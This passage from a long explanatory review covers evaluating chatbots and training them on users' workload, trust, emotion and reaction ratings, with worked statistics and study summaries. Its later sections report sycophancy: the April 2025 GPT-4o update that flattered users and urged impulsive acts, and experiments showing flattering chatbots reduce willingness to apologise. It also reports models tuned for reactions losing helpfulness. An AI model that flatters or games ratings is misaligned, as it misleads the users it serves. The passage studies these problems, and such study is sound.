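Neither group judged its own learning correctly. Practice scores alone would have made both tools look successful, and a survey would not have revealed the harm done by GPT Base. The study doesn't show that hints alone prevented this harm, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, and GPT-4 often made mistakes without them. Although students with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice, they did not score measurably better on the exam.

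### When feeling and result agree

People sometimes judge correctly whether a model helps them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave a random half of them GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Those with Copilot finished in about 56% less time. Participants estimated the gain in productivity at 35% on average, so they were right that Copilot helped and, if anything, underestimated how much. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also gave estimates, so some of the agreement may reflect what people expected.

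The effect was also large, and the task was short and self-contained, which probably made the benefit easier to notice. Becker and colleagues point out that such a task is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of the model's training data. The programmers in their own study worked on projects averaging more than a million lines of code, where they could lose time to small corrections.

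In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) found that satisfaction rose along with speed and quality. They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own line of work. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, received grades 18% higher from evaluators, and reported more satisfaction with the work. Their satisfaction alone would not have shown that they did better, because the students with GPT Tutor were also pleased with how they had done.

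### What to want from a workload or trust score

A lower workload score is an improvement when the model has removed effort that did not help the result, for instance by giving the tenant three clear lines instead of two screens of text. The score would fall just as far if the chatbot stopped mentioning the ambiguous clause, but then she would skip the checking and get the wrong answer.

The same holds for learning. The group work in the physics course was presumably harder than listening to a lecture, and the difficulty helped students learn. A developer who compared the two methods on workload alone would have chosen the lecture. The developer of a tutoring chatbot should therefore be suspicious of a fall in workload until a later test, taken without the chatbot, shows that students still learn as much. But a fall in workload is an improvement for a tool that fills in a form nobody needs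 to understand.

People should trust a system about as much as it deserves, so higher trust is not a sensible goal either. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers about leases, eight right and two wrong, and three people state how confident they are in each. The last column shows the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). A lower score is better.

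| | Confidence in the eight right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.18 |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Carla | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.04 |

Anna would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire. Ben's average confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy, but he can't tell which answers to doubt, so he is barely better protected from wrong answers than Anna. Carla has the same average confidence as Ben but a far better Brier score, because her confidence drops when the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot hedged its weaker answers, a user like Anna could become as good as Carla at telling which answers to doubt, and her trust rating would go down.

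Developers can't use the twelve-item trust scale for this comparison, because nobody knows what percentage of right answers warrants a trust rating of 5 out of 7. They have to ask users for the percentage chance that each answer is right.

### Running the evaluation

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Mina Lee and colleagues proposed a framework called HALIE. It scores the process of working with a model as well as the final output, collects the user's view as well as an outsider's, and separates what people prefer from what is good by some external standard. They tried it with four language models on five tasks, including crosswords, question answering and summarising. The model that performed best on its own was not always the best when people worked with it. Those models are now obsolete, but the three distinctions are still a useful checklist.

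For the developer with two lease chatbots, an evaluation could go as follows:

1. Fix the tasks and the correct results first. Here that could mean a housing lawyer's answers for 20 leases. Some of the leases should be ones that the chatbots tend to get wrong, or the evaluation can't detect misplaced trust. If the aim is learning, the result to check is a later test without the chatbot.
2. Assign the chatbots at random, after choosing the tasks. METR's follow-up shows what happens when people can avoid a condition they dislike. Comparing two chatbots makes this less likely than comparing a chatbot with none, because nobody has to give up AI.
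3. Hide which chatbot is which. Both should have the same name, layout and typing speed. At the end, the developer can ask people which one they think they had, and if most of them guess correctly, the blinding has failed.
4. Measure both sides in the right order. People rate their workload and confidence straight after each task, before anyone tells them how they did. The software records their final decision and the time they took.
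5. Report the results separately. In a combined score, a 20-point drop in workload might cancel out a 10-point drop in correct decisions, and readers would have no way of knowing.
6. Repeat the comparison with new people and new leases before announcing a winner.

The last step matters because picking the best of several versions favours versions that scored well by chance. Suppose five versions of a chatbot are equally demanding, and a developer tests each on a different 100 people whose workload scores have a standard deviation of 18 points. Each average has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the lowest of the five will on average be about two points below the true value. Testing that version on new people would, on average, remove this advantage.

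### How many people to test

The number of people depends on the smallest difference that the developer wants to detect. Call this difference $\delta$, and the standard deviation of the scores $\sigma$. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A conventional test calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So $\delta$ must equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

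$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times \sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a difference of 5 points on the NASA-TLX, with a standard deviation of 18, requires $2 \times 7.84 \times 324 / 25 = 203.2$ people per group, so 204 per group and 408 in all.

The developer needs fewer people if each of them tries both chatbots. When a person's two scores correlate at $\rho$, the total number of people is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times \sigma^2 \times (1-\rho)}{\delta^2}.$$

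With a correlation of 0.6, the result is 81.3, which rounds up to 82 people in total, a fifth of the number needed for two separate groups. Exact calculations for small samples add a person or two.

| Smallest difference to detect | Two groups, people in each | Everyone tries both ($\rho = 0.6$), people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51 | 21 |
| 5 points | 204 | 82 |
| 2.5 points | 813 | 326 |

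These inputs are realistic. The standard errors that *Synthetic TLX* reports for its human participants imply standard deviations between about 13 and 23 points. Its needlessly repetitive chatbot raised the average workload by 6.3 points on the 100-point scale, so a developer who wants to notice that kind of fault needs to detect a difference of about 5 points. The correlation is more of a guess. If it were only 0.3, the required sample size would rise from 82 to 143, so it would be wise to estimate the correlation in a small pilot.

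Having everyone try both chatbots doesn't suit every task. Once the tenant has learned her notice period from the first chatbot, she doesn't need the second. The developer should give her a different but equally difficult lease each time, and vary the order of the chatbots and the lease used with each one from person to person. Even this doesn't work for tutoring, because students bring what they learned in the first session to the second.

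A sample large enough for the workload score can also be far too small for the accuracy score. Suppose each group has 204 people, each person handles one lease, and 70% of each group get it right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 9 better. The developer could report "no significant loss of accuracy" when the new chatbot had caused one user in eleven to make a mistake. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with the same 80% chance would take 1,372 people per group. Giving each person several leases reduces that number, but less than proportionally, because the same people tend to get several wrong.

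The developer should therefore decide before the test how much accuracy they are willing to lose, such as three points, and approve the less tiring chatbot only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Several research groups have tried to save effort by using language models in place of human users. For *Synthetic TLX*, published in September 2026, agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in the NASA-TLX for the same three tasks as the human participants: drafting an email, shopping on a website and solving a mystery with a chatbot. The agents matched people's ratings best when they carried out the task themselves, instead of only reading about it, and the prompt told them to imagine being a person. With this method, the correlation between the agents' average ratings and people's reached 0.83 on the chatbot task.

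That figure flatters the method. It comes from 54 pairs of averages, which include all six items of the questionnaire, and anyone could guess that chatting takes more mental than physical effort. The totals, out of 600, are a harder test:

| Task | Rated by | Original version | More complex task | Worse presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email | Agents | 57 | 92 | 112 |
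| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Website | Agents | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Agents | 102 | 138 | 133 |

Whenever a version was more demanding than the original, the agents rated it as more demanding. But on the website they rated the complex task as more demanding than the bad presentation, while people did the opposite. The agents also reversed people's order on the email task, although the difference between people's two scores there could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 made the same reversal on the email task. Among the original versions of the three tasks, the agents rated the website the most demanding, although people found it by far the least demanding.

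The researchers show that rescaling the agents' scores to match human ones brings the numbers much closer. Rescaling requires human data, and it can't correct a reversed order, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order. The agents also differ far less from one another than people do. On the original email task, the standard deviation on the 100-point scale was about 23 points for people's scores and about 2 for the agents', so a developer can't use the agents to find out which users struggle.

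In EmoHarbor, the emotional-support project described earlier, Ye and colleagues built a more elaborate simulated user from three agents. One simulates what a person with a given profile would think and feel after each reply, another writes the person's next message, and the third rates the conversation on ten dimensions. To test the ratings, the researchers compared them with participants' own ratings of real conversations. For a judge given only the text, the correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.22 to 0.43, depending on the dimension. Adding the user's profile and simulated thoughts raised the correlations to between 0.41 (for empathy) and 0.61 (for improvement in mood). Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only 37% of the variation in people's ratings.

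This test covered the rating of real conversations, but the benchmark also simulates the conversations, and the researchers checked those mainly by asking people which of two simulated dialogues seemed more human. The ranking of the models is also open to doubt because the rating agent runs on Qwen3-235B, which got the top score among the 20 models, with 4.13 out of 5 against 4.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from its training in Chinese, the language of the study. It may also give higher ratings to responses in its own style.

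EmoHarbor does not measure actual quality. One of its dimensions is whether the user's problem was resolved, but it scores this by the simulated user's impression at the end of the chat. A reply that made a worried employee feel better would score well even if it led him into a disastrous meeting with his manager.

On tasks with a right answer, simulated users do better than real people. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, whereas fewer than 35% of real people did. Their choices of what to do were also more uniform than expected. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. Their accuracy on a scenario was only weakly related to real people's accuracy in choosing what to do, and not related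 at all in naming conditions. A simulated patient probably describes its symptoms in full and remembers the reply, and so avoids the failures found in the human study.

Newer models won't necessarily fix this. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* also tested how well language models could predict its participants' choices. The models reproduced the overall pattern, including the stronger biases under load, but had mixed results in predicting individual choices. GPT-4 family models matched people better than GPT-5 did.

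Simulated users are still good enough for a first pass. A developer could use them to check whether a new version of a chatbot is obviously more tedious than the last, and fix it before testing it on people. They are a poor basis for choosing between two different designs. *Synthetic TLX* went wrong on that kind of comparison, and it also advises caution there. Simulated users also save less money than one might expect. Participants in the study each received $10, plus a possible $5 bonus, for about half an hour. At that rate, testing two chatbots on 82 people would cost at most $1,230 before platform fees.

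## Turning reported feelings and workload into a training objective

If neither lease chatbot is good enough, the developer may want to train a better one on the ratings users have already given. Training needs a score for each answer, but questionnaires don't supply one directly, because people use the scales differently and a single rating may cover a whole conversation.

### Comparing answers within each person

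Suppose two users read the same two answers about notice periods and rate the workload of each from 0 to 100:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 80 | 60 |
| Second user | 30 | 20 |

Suppose two users both find a short answer easier than a long one, but the first tends to give higher workload scores. If the developer pools the raw scores, the first user's short answer (60) appears to take more effort than the second user's long one (30). These differences in scoring would cancel out if everyone rated every answer, but most people rate only a few. If the first user had rated only the short answer and the second only the long one, a reward model would learn that long answers are easier.

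Comparing the answers within each person solves this. Each user contributes one preference pair in which the short answer is the chosen one. The two pairs agree, and the developer can train on them with the usual loss.

A pair doesn't record how much the two ratings differ. To keep that information, the developer can subtract each person's average from their ratings, which gives +10 and −10 for the first user and +5 and −5 for the second. The first user then counts for twice as much, perhaps only because she uses more of the scale. Dividing by each person's standard deviation corrects for that, but with only two ratings per person the result is always +1 and −1, which gives no more information than the pair.

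Preference pairs are unreliable when the two answers' ratings differ only slightly. If one person's ratings of equally demanding answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a true difference of 20 points produces the wrong label about 8% of the time, and a true difference of 5 points about 36% of the time. Treating close ratings as ties is therefore sensible. Both answers should also respond to the same prompt, because otherwise the difference in ratings will partly reflect how hard each question is.

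*TIGER* (2026) applies a similar principle to reward models trained on researchers' scores for research ideas, from −2 to 2. Its developers chose the version of a reward model that best reproduced a researcher's own ordering of ideas, and they didn't convert the scores to a common scale across researchers.

### Crediting a session rating to single answers

A rating at the end of a session doesn't show which answer led to it. Suppose the tenant's chatbot gives her three clear answers and the two-screen one, and she rates the session 20 points more demanding than usual. The simplest method gives all four answers the same score, so training discourages the three clear answers along with the long one.

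Some of this error averages out over many conversations, because long answers occur more often in demanding sessions. But learning is slow, especially from long sessions. If every answer affects the rating equally and independently, one answer accounts for a quarter of the variation in ratings of four-answer sessions, but only 1% in hundred-answer sessions. More data also doesn't help separate the effects of behaviours that always occur together. If a chatbot apologises after every mistake and at no other time, training will penalise the apologies as much as the mistakes.

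A better method is to learn the split. Write $R$ for the session rating, $a_t$ for the answer at turn $t$, $s_t$ for the conversation before it, and $r$ for the reward model. Training makes the scores of the answers add up to the rating, by minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{session}} = \Big(R - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2.$$

Conversations contain different mixtures of answers, so the reward model can learn which kinds go with high ratings. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used this idea in a method called GELI. Their data came from 1,656 video conversations between pairs of people, lasting 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, each person rated how positive or negative they had felt. GELI adds a second loss based on the listener's face, where $f_t$ is 1 if software classified the listener's expression as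 positive and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{session}} + (1-\lambda)\,\big(f_t - r(s_t,a_t)\big)^2.$$

Predicting the average rating for every conversation gave a squared error of 245. The learned split reduced it to 172 without facial expressions and 177 with them, so including them did not help predict the rating. Giving every turn equal credit gave a much higher error of 394, though that method isn't designed to make the turn scores add up to the rating.

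The researchers then used the reward model to tune Llama 2 and report consistent improvements in human evaluations of its conversation. GELI is therefore an example of tuning a language model on recorded questionnaire ratings of how people felt. However, those people were rating a human partner. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

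*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model, o3-mini, to divide the final rating among one speaker's remarks, based on the transcript. In one version, o3-mini also receives written descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and facial expression. A small reward model then learns to predict the resulting scores from the text alone. The paper reports better human evaluations than earlier methods, again from single training runs. A language model might guess from one transcript that the two-screen answer was the problem, but nobody asked the listeners which remarks had affected them.

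Both methods assume that a session rating is the sum of contributions from each answer. That is doubtful for workload, because one baffling answer may determine the whole rating. A simple remedy is to pick one answer at random in each session and ask the user to rate it, which takes one question and gives a direct label for that answer.

### Combining workload with quality

A developer can't train on workload alone, because the least demanding answer is often a useless one. Write $Q$ for the quality of an answer and $W$ for its workload, both from 0 to 100. Suppose that the chatbot can give the tenant either a full answer ($Q=90$, $W=70$) or a bare one that leaves out the ambiguous clause ($Q=60$, $W=15$). Here is what three objectives would choose:

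| Objective | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise $Q-\lambda W$ | Full answer if $\lambda=0.5$ (55 against 52.5); bare answer if $\lambda=0.6$ (51 against 48) |
| Limit on workload | Maximise $Q$ subject to $W\le b$ | Bare answer if $b=50$ |
| Separate reward models | Write several answers, keep those with $Q\ge Q_{\max}-\varepsilon$, and show the one with the lowest $W$ | Full answer if $\varepsilon=5$ |

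With a weighted sum of quality and ease, enough ease can make up for any loss of quality, and a small change in the weight reverses the choice. A limit on workload rules out the full answer, no matter how much better it is. Separate reward models with this selection rule give the tenant the full answer regardless of how tiring it is.

The conflict disappears if the chatbot can also write a short answer that mentions the ambiguous clause ($Q=85$, $W=30$). That answer is then best under all three objectives, at every setting in the table. So before choosing an objective, it is worth checking whether the model can already produce answers that are both easy and good.

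In training, developers usually apply a limit to the average over many prompts, so that a hard question can still have a demanding answer. One common way to enforce it is a weighted sum whose weight changes after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar W - b)\big),$$

where $\bar W$ is the average workload of the batch and $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises while the answers are too demanding and falls once they are within the limit.

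For the lease chatbot, it would be better to set a minimum for quality and minimise $W$ subject to $Q\ge q$. The developer then decides how much accuracy to give up, as in the evaluation, and training can reduce workload only while quality stays at or above $q$. Using separate reward models to choose between answers offers similar protection, and the developer can change the selection rule without retraining anything. But the system has to write several answers for every prompt, and it can only choose from what the model already writes.

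### What researchers have tried with effort

No published work appears to have tuned a language model on workload or trust ratings collected from people. The closest attempts at reducing effort use a weighted sum and estimate effort without such ratings.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a model on programming and research tasks with simulated users who gave vague instructions. The model could ask the user questions. A question counted as low-effort if the user could answer it from the original, precise request, medium-effort if the user had to think and then say they didn't know, and high-effort if answering would take extra work, such as reading code. The reward was the sum of three parts:

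- **Task success**, such as finding the right functions in a program.
- **User effort**, with 0.05 added if all questions were low-effort, and 0.1 taken off for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.
- **Preferences**, for following the user's wishes about how to interact.

When rewarded only for task success, the model scored 56.8 out of 100 at finding the right functions, and 42% of sessions required only low effort from the user. Adding the effort term to the reward raised that share to 87% and lowered the task score slightly, to 55.5. The effort measure also partly reflects accuracy, because a wrong solution to a vague request counted as high effort if the model had asked no questions.

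The researchers then had 33 people with programming experience test the model trained on all three parts. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people gave it a higher overall rating than the untrained model (3.75 against 3.45), but it solved hardly any more problems (71% against 70%). It also asked more high-effort questions than the untrained model, even though training had penalised them heavily. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the gap between simulated and real effort.

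The reward in *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) also adds up task success, time and a term based on cognitive load theory, but it trains a program that decides when students can use AI, not the language model.

Simulations of human movement show the danger of penalizing effort too heavily. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), simulated people had to point at a moving target, and the reward subtracted a penalty for effort. With one way of calculating effort, a large penalty led the simulated person not to move. A chatbot trained with a large penalty for users' effort might give answers that are easy to read because they contain almost nothing.

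*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording annotators' brain signals with EEG while they label answers. Developers could use the signals as an extra reward, use them to penalize answers that produce negative feelings, or train the reward model to predict them along with the ratings. According to the paper, EEG should add little to the cost of a labelling session, which seems optimistic given the calibration that most decoders need. Mihić Zidar and colleagues also intend their EEG measures of workload and agreement as possible training signals. So far, the working examples involve robots. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* reports the best results when the brain signal had a weight of 0.3 in the reward.

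### Rewards from a simulated user's emotions

With simulated users, developers can collect as many emotion ratings as they like. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort people. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, played users with a given personality, problem and hidden intention. After each reply, it updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward for a dialogue of $T$ turns was the last score, $e_T$, divided by 100:

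$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

The researchers wrote 500 scenarios, and each dialogue lasted up to ten turns. The best version, which had to write out its reasoning before each reply, raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2. Its scores for other abilities hardly changed, going from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics benchmark, from 26.7 to 28.0 on programming, and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions.

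The score of 79.2 comes from the same kind of simulated user that supplied the reward. The same model scored 59.6 with a version that was more reserved and harder to please. A model trained with the harsher simulated user did worse with both, scoring 66.4 with ordinary simulated users and 44.7 with harsh ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model has difficulty discovering what works when the user gives little feedback.

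They call the emotion scores "verifiable" because the simulated user calculates each change by following a set series of reasoning steps. This makes the scores easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that a real person would feel better.

A score after every reply can also avoid the credit problem. A developer could reward each reply by the change in score it caused, $e_t - e_{t-1}$. These changes add up exactly to the overall change, $e_T - e_0$, so the developer doesn't have to guess how to divide the final rating among the replies. The same method would work with real people who rated their mood after each answer, if they tolerated being asked so often.

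### Learning from what users write

People often say what they think of an answer without being asked, for example by replying "That's too long" or "Great, thanks". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

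This feedback was hard to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models would probably do better. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In one of the two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise came from users who were trying to get the model to do something harmful and praised it when it complied.

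The researchers then tried several ways of training on the feedback. Encouraging answers that got praise and discouraging those that got complaints produced mixed results. Vicuna-7B, for example, did not improve on a benchmark of short questions, and its score on a harder benchmark based on real requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the dataset.

They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that users had complained about, and trained smaller models on the new versions. They gave it the complaint in one condition and only the original request in the other. Testing two models with two datasets gave four comparisons. Using the complaint raised the score on the short questions in three of them, by 0.15 to 0.55 points out of 10, but lowered the score on the harder benchmark in all four, by between 4 and 20 points.

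One possible reason is that a complaint shows what one user wanted, and other users may want something else. If the tenant writes "That's too long", a shorter answer is better for her, but another tenant may want every clause explained. When a reward model compared the rewritten answers from one of the datasets, those based on the complaint won 48% of the time if the model was given the complaint and 19% if it wasn't. Liu and colleagues also assume that feedback always refers to the latest answer, although a user may be complaining about an earlier one.

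### Training on reactions from millions of messages

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment with recorded reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, and call their method RLUF. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

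They trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether an answer would get a heart. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. They then tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three separate reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Each had its own set of prompts. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts varied. At least a million prompts from real users went to each version:

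| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Users gave a heart to only about one answer in a thousand, so the 28% gain is about 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 19%. The interval should probably be wider, because it was calculated as if all prompts were independent, and one person may send many.

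The separate reward models made the drop in helpfulness visible, but training combined their scores in a weighted sum, so a higher score for hearts could offset a lower one for helpfulness. The more heavily tuned version also began saying goodbye for no reason. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness.

### People who don't answer

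RLUF treats an answer without a heart as a negative example, so a delighted user who never presses the heart counts the same as a disappointed one. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the reward model partly learns which conversations tend to get hearts. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes some of this bias, but the people who give hearts still decide which style is rewarded, and a tenant with a legal question probably has little influence.

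Questionnaires have the same problem, and fatigue can make it worse. Suppose 1,000 people receive short answers and 1,000 receive long ones. Of the satisfied users, 5% fill in the form. Those who dislike the short answers are annoyed, and 20% of them respond. Those who dislike the long answers are worn out, and only 2% respond:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 600 |
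| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 400 |
| Forms from satisfied users | 40 | 30 |
| Forms from dissatisfied users | 40 | 8 |
| Satisfied, according to the forms | 50% | 79% |

Short answers satisfied 80% of users and long answers satisfied 60%, but a reward model trained on the forms would learn to score long answers higher. Collecting more forms in the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain.

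The standard correction is to weight each form by $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that such a person responds. With the right probabilities, the 8 forms from worn-out users would count as 400, and the result would be correct. But $p$ depends on how people felt, which the developer doesn't know for those who didn't respond. Estimating $p$ from recorded facts, such as the time of day or the length of the chat, corrects the bias only to the extent that those facts predict how people felt.

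Within-person comparison doesn't correct for nonresponse either, because someone who never responds contributes no pairs. A better approach is to choose a few hundred users at random and pay them enough that nearly all respond. If their ratings differ from the volunteers' ratings, the developer should correct the volunteers' ratings before training on them.

### Giving the model physiological data as input

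A model can also receive a human measure as part of its prompt, which requires no training. Researchers have built such systems for stress support, sleep advice and problematic smartphone use. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a system that adjusts the depth and style of its answers to the user's EEG and eye movements, and a study comparing it with an ordinary model.

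In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on persuasion. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants didn't know during the first two conversations that the model could receive this data.

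In those conversations, people rated the model 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four, they moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant, though this may be because those conversations always came last.

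It's unclear whether the body signals caused the effect, because the model got either both the data and the instructions or neither. Instructions to judge someone's mood and choose a tone might make a model more persuasive by themselves. In an earlier check, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation in replies written with the instructions alone, but that check didn't measure persuasion. A better control would keep the instructions and supply another person's heart and pupil data.

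## What goes wrong when a model is trained to feel better

Training a model on people's ratings rewards answers that make a good impression. If better answers make better impressions, users benefit. But a model can also raise its ratings by becoming more pleasant without becoming more useful, and the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

### Picking the best-rated of 16 answers

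Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to the tenant's question and shows her the one with the highest perceived quality. An answer's perceived quality is $P = Q + L$, where $Q$ is its actual quality and $L$ is its pleasantness, which covers everything that raises $P$ without improving the answer, such as flattery or a confident tone.

Assume that $Q$ and $L$ are normally distributed across the answers, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_L$ and correlation $\rho$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Compared with an answer picked at random, the winner's perceived and actual quality are higher by

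$$\Delta P = 1.77\,\sigma_P, \qquad \Delta Q = 1.77\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_L}{\sigma_P}, \qquad \sigma_P = \sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_L^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_L}.$$

Here are three cases, with one unit equal to one standard deviation of actual quality:

| How pleasantness varies | Perceived quality | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|
| As much as actual quality, independently | +2.5 | +1.25 |
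| Twice as much, independently | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| Twice as much, with a correlation of −0.6 | +2.8 | −0.2 |

In the first case, half of the apparent gain is real, and in the second, only a fifth is. In the third, the tenant would do slightly better with a random answer than with the best-rated one, although she would rate it 2.8 units lower. Quality and pleasantness are negatively correlated when the things that make an answer better, such as a warning about an ambiguous clause, also make it less pleasant. If pleasantness varies twice as much as quality, any correlation below −0.5 makes the best-rated answer worse than average.

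Under the normal assumption, choosing from more answers makes these effects larger but never reverses them. Real ratings can behave differently. Suppose that, in the first case, one answer in 100 flatters the user so much that it gains 10 extra units of pleasantness and is almost always chosen over the others. Choosing from four answers then raises actual quality by about 0.7, and choosing from 16 raises it by 1.1. Choosing from 100 raises it by only 0.8, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is a flattering answer. This is over-optimisation, which means raising a measure so far that further gains in it give the developer less of what they wanted. The risk is greater with tuning than with selection, because tuning makes the flattering answers more common.

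### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too much. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report how heavily it weighted the click reward or give results from a version trained without it, so we can't tell how much of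 the sycophancy that reward caused.

OpenAI said its automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response. None of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when user tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

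### How people rate a flattering model

OpenAI's account contains no measurements of what flattery did to users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, supply some from three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. A 2025 preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports how those 800 people rated the chatbots:

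| After discussing a real conflict | Flattering chatbot compared with critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher |

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, but the researchers instructed one to treat the person's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The 9% gap in rated quality is therefore between a flattering chatbot and a reproachful one, rather than between a flattering chatbot and a neutral one. A chatbot that took the user's side only when they deserved it might have scored closer to the flattering one.

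The third experiment also had no standard for who was right, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. It shows that flattery changed people's judgements, but not that it made them wrong. The imagined disputes are better evidence of whether flattery misled people, because their answers can be compared with the Reddit verdict, though that verdict is only popular opinion. In those disputes, the flattering reply raised people's belief that they were in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

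People did not seem to recognise the flattery. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot described it as objective or fair about as often as those who talked to the critical one. In one of the imagined disputes, telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to their judgements.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 commercial and open models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters had been judged in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. All the posts had the same verdict, so this test counts any error in the poster's favour as flattery and can't detect a model that is too harsh.

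*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a reward model's failure to learn them. If so, using gaze or response time to predict preference labels more accurately would not remove it.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

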